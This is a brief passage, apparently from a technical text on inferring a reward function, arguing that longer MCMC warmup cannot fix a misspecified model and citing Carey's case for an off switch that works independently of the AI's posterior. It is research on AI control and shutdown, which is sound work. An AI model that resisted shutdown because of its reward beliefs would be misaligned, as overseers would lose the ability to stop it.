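Longer warmup can't correct a model that treats a consistent error as random noise, fits one reward to people who disagree, or leaves the true reward out of the prior. A designer has to fix these by changing the model or collecting a different kind of evidence. Because the designer can't tell from the chains which of these errors are present, Carey's case for an off switch that works independently of the posterior applies even when the sampling is perfect.
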